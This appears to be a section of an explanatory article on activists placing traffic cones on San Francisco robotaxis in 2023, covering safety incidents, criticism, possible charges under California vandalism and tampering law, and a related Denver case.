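### What reporters saw

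The members found it hard to tell whether a car was empty. On 8 July they tried to cone a Waymo whose windows were too dark to see through, and a woman inside swore at them and shouted, "I'm in here". Mission Local called it "a notable failure". Afterwards they agreed to say "clear" once they were sure a car was empty.

Something similar happened in August, when Kerr watched activists run into an intersection with their cones towards a car that one of them had wrongly declared empty. The passengers had heard of coning and laughed, and the activists wished them good night. Not every passenger would laugh, because someone alone in a driverless car at night cannot drive away from masked strangers running towards it.

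The activists took most of the physical risk themselves. In NPR's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*, the print version of Kerr's report, two of them "dart into a busy street on a hill" and sprint at a robotaxi. They were trusting human drivers to notice people in dark clothes and the robotaxi to stop, even though a member had complained to Vice that the cars had begun to inch into crosswalks in a way that felt "intimidating and menacing". A participant named Dasha acknowledged to McFadden "a physical danger of putting a cone on a Waymo", but weighed it against the dangers of the cars themselves, such as blocked fire trucks and injured pedestrians. None of these reporters described anyone getting hurt from coning.

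The August outing also fits poorly with the July rule about intersections, since the Waymo that Kerr saw coned was left standing at a busy one. The activists still cared what a stalled car would block, as one of them warns the others on the recording, "Not in the crosswalk". But they seem to have cared less about intersections than the first version of the rules suggests.

### Adding to the blockages

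Critics pointed out that the group was protesting against stalled robotaxis by stalling more of them. The SFMTA tweeted that it "does not endorse ANY actions that may increase the number of disabled AVs". In the same statement, which Mission Local printed, the agency repeated its concern, shared by the activists, that disabled robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews and public transport.

SFist (2023) objected to blocking traffic and stealing cones, but said that a weakness this easy to exploit deserved public discussion and that the "late-night pranksters" might be helping to test the cars.

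The group said its rules kept the protest "provocative" instead of disruptive. An organiser also told Kerr, "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are." This defence is weaker than it sounds. The cones brought publicity, but if the cars were already failing often enough to prove the point, each coned car added a blockage without adding much evidence.

The delays were probably small in total. On the group's best night of the first week, if company staff had reached every car within ten minutes, the cars would have blocked a lane for:

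10 cars × 10 minutes = 100 minutes

That time would have been spread over several streets late in the evening. Staff probably took longer in many cases, so the real figure may have been several times higher. No known report describes a coned car holding up a bus, an ambulance or a fire engine, but nobody seems to have kept a record.

Still, the claim that nobody was inconvenienced goes too far. A car stopped in the middle of a street delays whoever is behind it, and the group did not always seem to mind. Members told Mission Local that their "enemies are cars, not people in cars". Yet on 23 July, in a tweet that KPIX reproduced, the group joked that "Comrade Cruise" had penned drivers in, as police kettle a crowd, by stalling two of its cars at opposite ends of a block. The tweet did not mention cones, so the cars may have failed by themselves, but they still trapped the drivers between them.

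Taking cones from the street raised a smaller safety question. Members said they picked up abandoned cones and avoided any that were marking hazards. A reader commenting on Mission Local's story asked how they could tell, since workers often put out cones for hazards that are hard to see and may be overhead. It is a fair question, and the group's only safeguard was its members' judgement. The PG&E cones were also someone's property, though a member joked that cones "migrate" and, like umbrellas, have no real owner.

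### The charge of vandalism

Waymo used the word "vandalism", which California law defines in section 594 of the Penal Code. People commit vandalism if they maliciously damage or destroy someone else's property, or deface it "with graffiti or other inscribed material" (Justia, *CA Penal Code § 594*, 2024). Legislators last amended the section in 2011, so the same wording applied in July 2023.

A cone resting on a hood is not an inscription and destroys nothing, so coning would be vandalism only if it damaged the car. Vice asked Waymo how coning could count as vandalism under this definition and had received no answer when it published its story. Waymo might have argued that putting a car out of service for a while damages it, but the section does not define damage, and that argument would stretch the word's ordinary meaning.

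A scratch would have changed the legal position, because the law sets no minimum amount of damage. Damage worth less than $400 can bring up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The maximum fine rises to $10,000 for damage of $400 or more, and to $50,000 for damage of $10,000 or more. A prosecutor would still have to show that the person acted maliciously, which may be difficult if they set the cone down gently and scratched the paint by accident.

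On the evidence available, then, coning as the group described it was probably not vandalism.

### Tampering and interference

California's Vehicle Code also restricts what people may do to someone else's vehicle. Another reader of Mission Local's story listed three sections that might make coning illegal, and added that coning as a group could bring a conspiracy charge.

Section 10852 fits best. It forbids anyone, alone or with others, to "wilfully injure or tamper with any vehicle" without the owner's consent, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025). Tampering is therefore an offence even if it doesn't damage the car. The Shouse Law Group, a law firm, defines tampering as "to interfere with" and describes the offence as a misdemeanour carrying up to a year in jail. Coning was deliberate, the companies had not consented, and its purpose was to interfere with the car.

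A prosecutor would have had a reasonable case under this section, and a much better one than for vandalism. The defence would be that "tamper" suggests more direct physical interference. The law firm's examples include taking a neighbour's licence plate and removing the hood ornament from a Porsche, whereas a cone removes nothing and alters no part of the car. A law firm's definition also does not bind a court.

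Section 21701 is harder to apply because of the word "driver". According to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2026), it forbids wilfully interfering with a vehicle's driver or mechanism "in such manner as to affect the driver's control". If the software counts as the driver, a cone that stops the car clearly affects the driver's control. If only a person can be a driver, an empty robotaxi has none and the section may not apply. The exceptions for driving examiners and instructors suggest that legislators were thinking of a person at the wheel.

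Section 10853 fits worst. Legislators enacted it in 1959, and the version in Justia's *2011 California Code, Vehicle Code Section 10853* (2011) forbids three things:

- climbing into or onto a vehicle in order to commit malicious mischief or another crime
- trying to manipulate the brakes, levers or any "other mechanism or device" of a vehicle that is at rest and unattended
- setting such a vehicle in motion

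The activists did not need to climb on the cars, and they were trying to stop the cars, not start them. A prosecutor would have to make two strained, though not impossible, arguments: that putting a cone on the hood counts as manipulating a device, perhaps a sensor, and that an empty robotaxi waiting at a light is unattended even when company staff can contact it remotely.

### What police and prosecutors did

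Waymo said it would notify law enforcement of any unsafe interference with its cars. Mission Local asked the San Francisco police whether coning was a crime but had received no reply when it published its story. The activists were unsure whether it was legal. They admitted that the cones were legally "more edgy" than their earlier protests, and they wore masks and withheld their names.

No known report describes police citing or arresting a member of Safe Street Rebel for coning, but that does not make it legal. Officers would have had to identify masked people who left within seconds, for an act that had apparently caused no damage.

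The police did act when somebody damaged the cars. In June 2024 a company reported slashed tyres on 20 driverless vehicles over three days, and officers arrested a suspect, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles 24-072* (2024).

The closest thing to a prosecution for coning came in August 2025, when prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism over a series of attacks on Waymos. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced the charges. In the first incident, on 4 July, he allegedly dived onto a car's hood and put a cone on its sensors. In the others he allegedly damaged tyres, a mirror, a sensor and windscreen wipers, and stamped on the windscreen of a Waymo with a passenger inside until it caved in.

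Three counts were for damage of more than $400 and one was for less. The prosecutors did not publicly match counts to incidents, but the lesser count probably concerns the cone incident, since that is the only one for which they described no damage. The case is still weak evidence about ordinary coning, because a man who throws himself onto a hood can dent it, and the lesser charge also relied on his earlier vandalism convictions. The announcement does not connect him with Safe Street Rebel.

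### The Denver case

Prosecutors in Denver faced a similar question in November 2026 about the man who trapped Waymos with cones and threw eggs at them. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the district attorney, initially told the Denver Post, as quoted by Tangermann. The prosecutors considered it a civil matter, according to Slashdot.

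Jablow was less definite with another local outlet, Denverite. He said the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney to find "the most appropriate legal mechanism to make this behavior stop". Waymo said it had suffered a loss because it had to take the cars out of service and clean them. Tangermann put the total cost at roughly $2,000, or about $67 per attack if that covers all 30 or so the company counted.

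The Denver case doesn't settle whether coning was a crime in San Francisco, even though the Denver man went further than Safe Street Rebel by leaving the cars covered in egg. The prosecutors who doubted that this was a crime were applying Colorado law, and Jablow's first answer depended entirely on damage. California's tampering law does not require damage, so a San Francisco prosecutor could have accepted the same reasoning about vandalism and still brought a charge under section 10852.

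On 3 December, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still investigating whether the Denver man had committed a crime.
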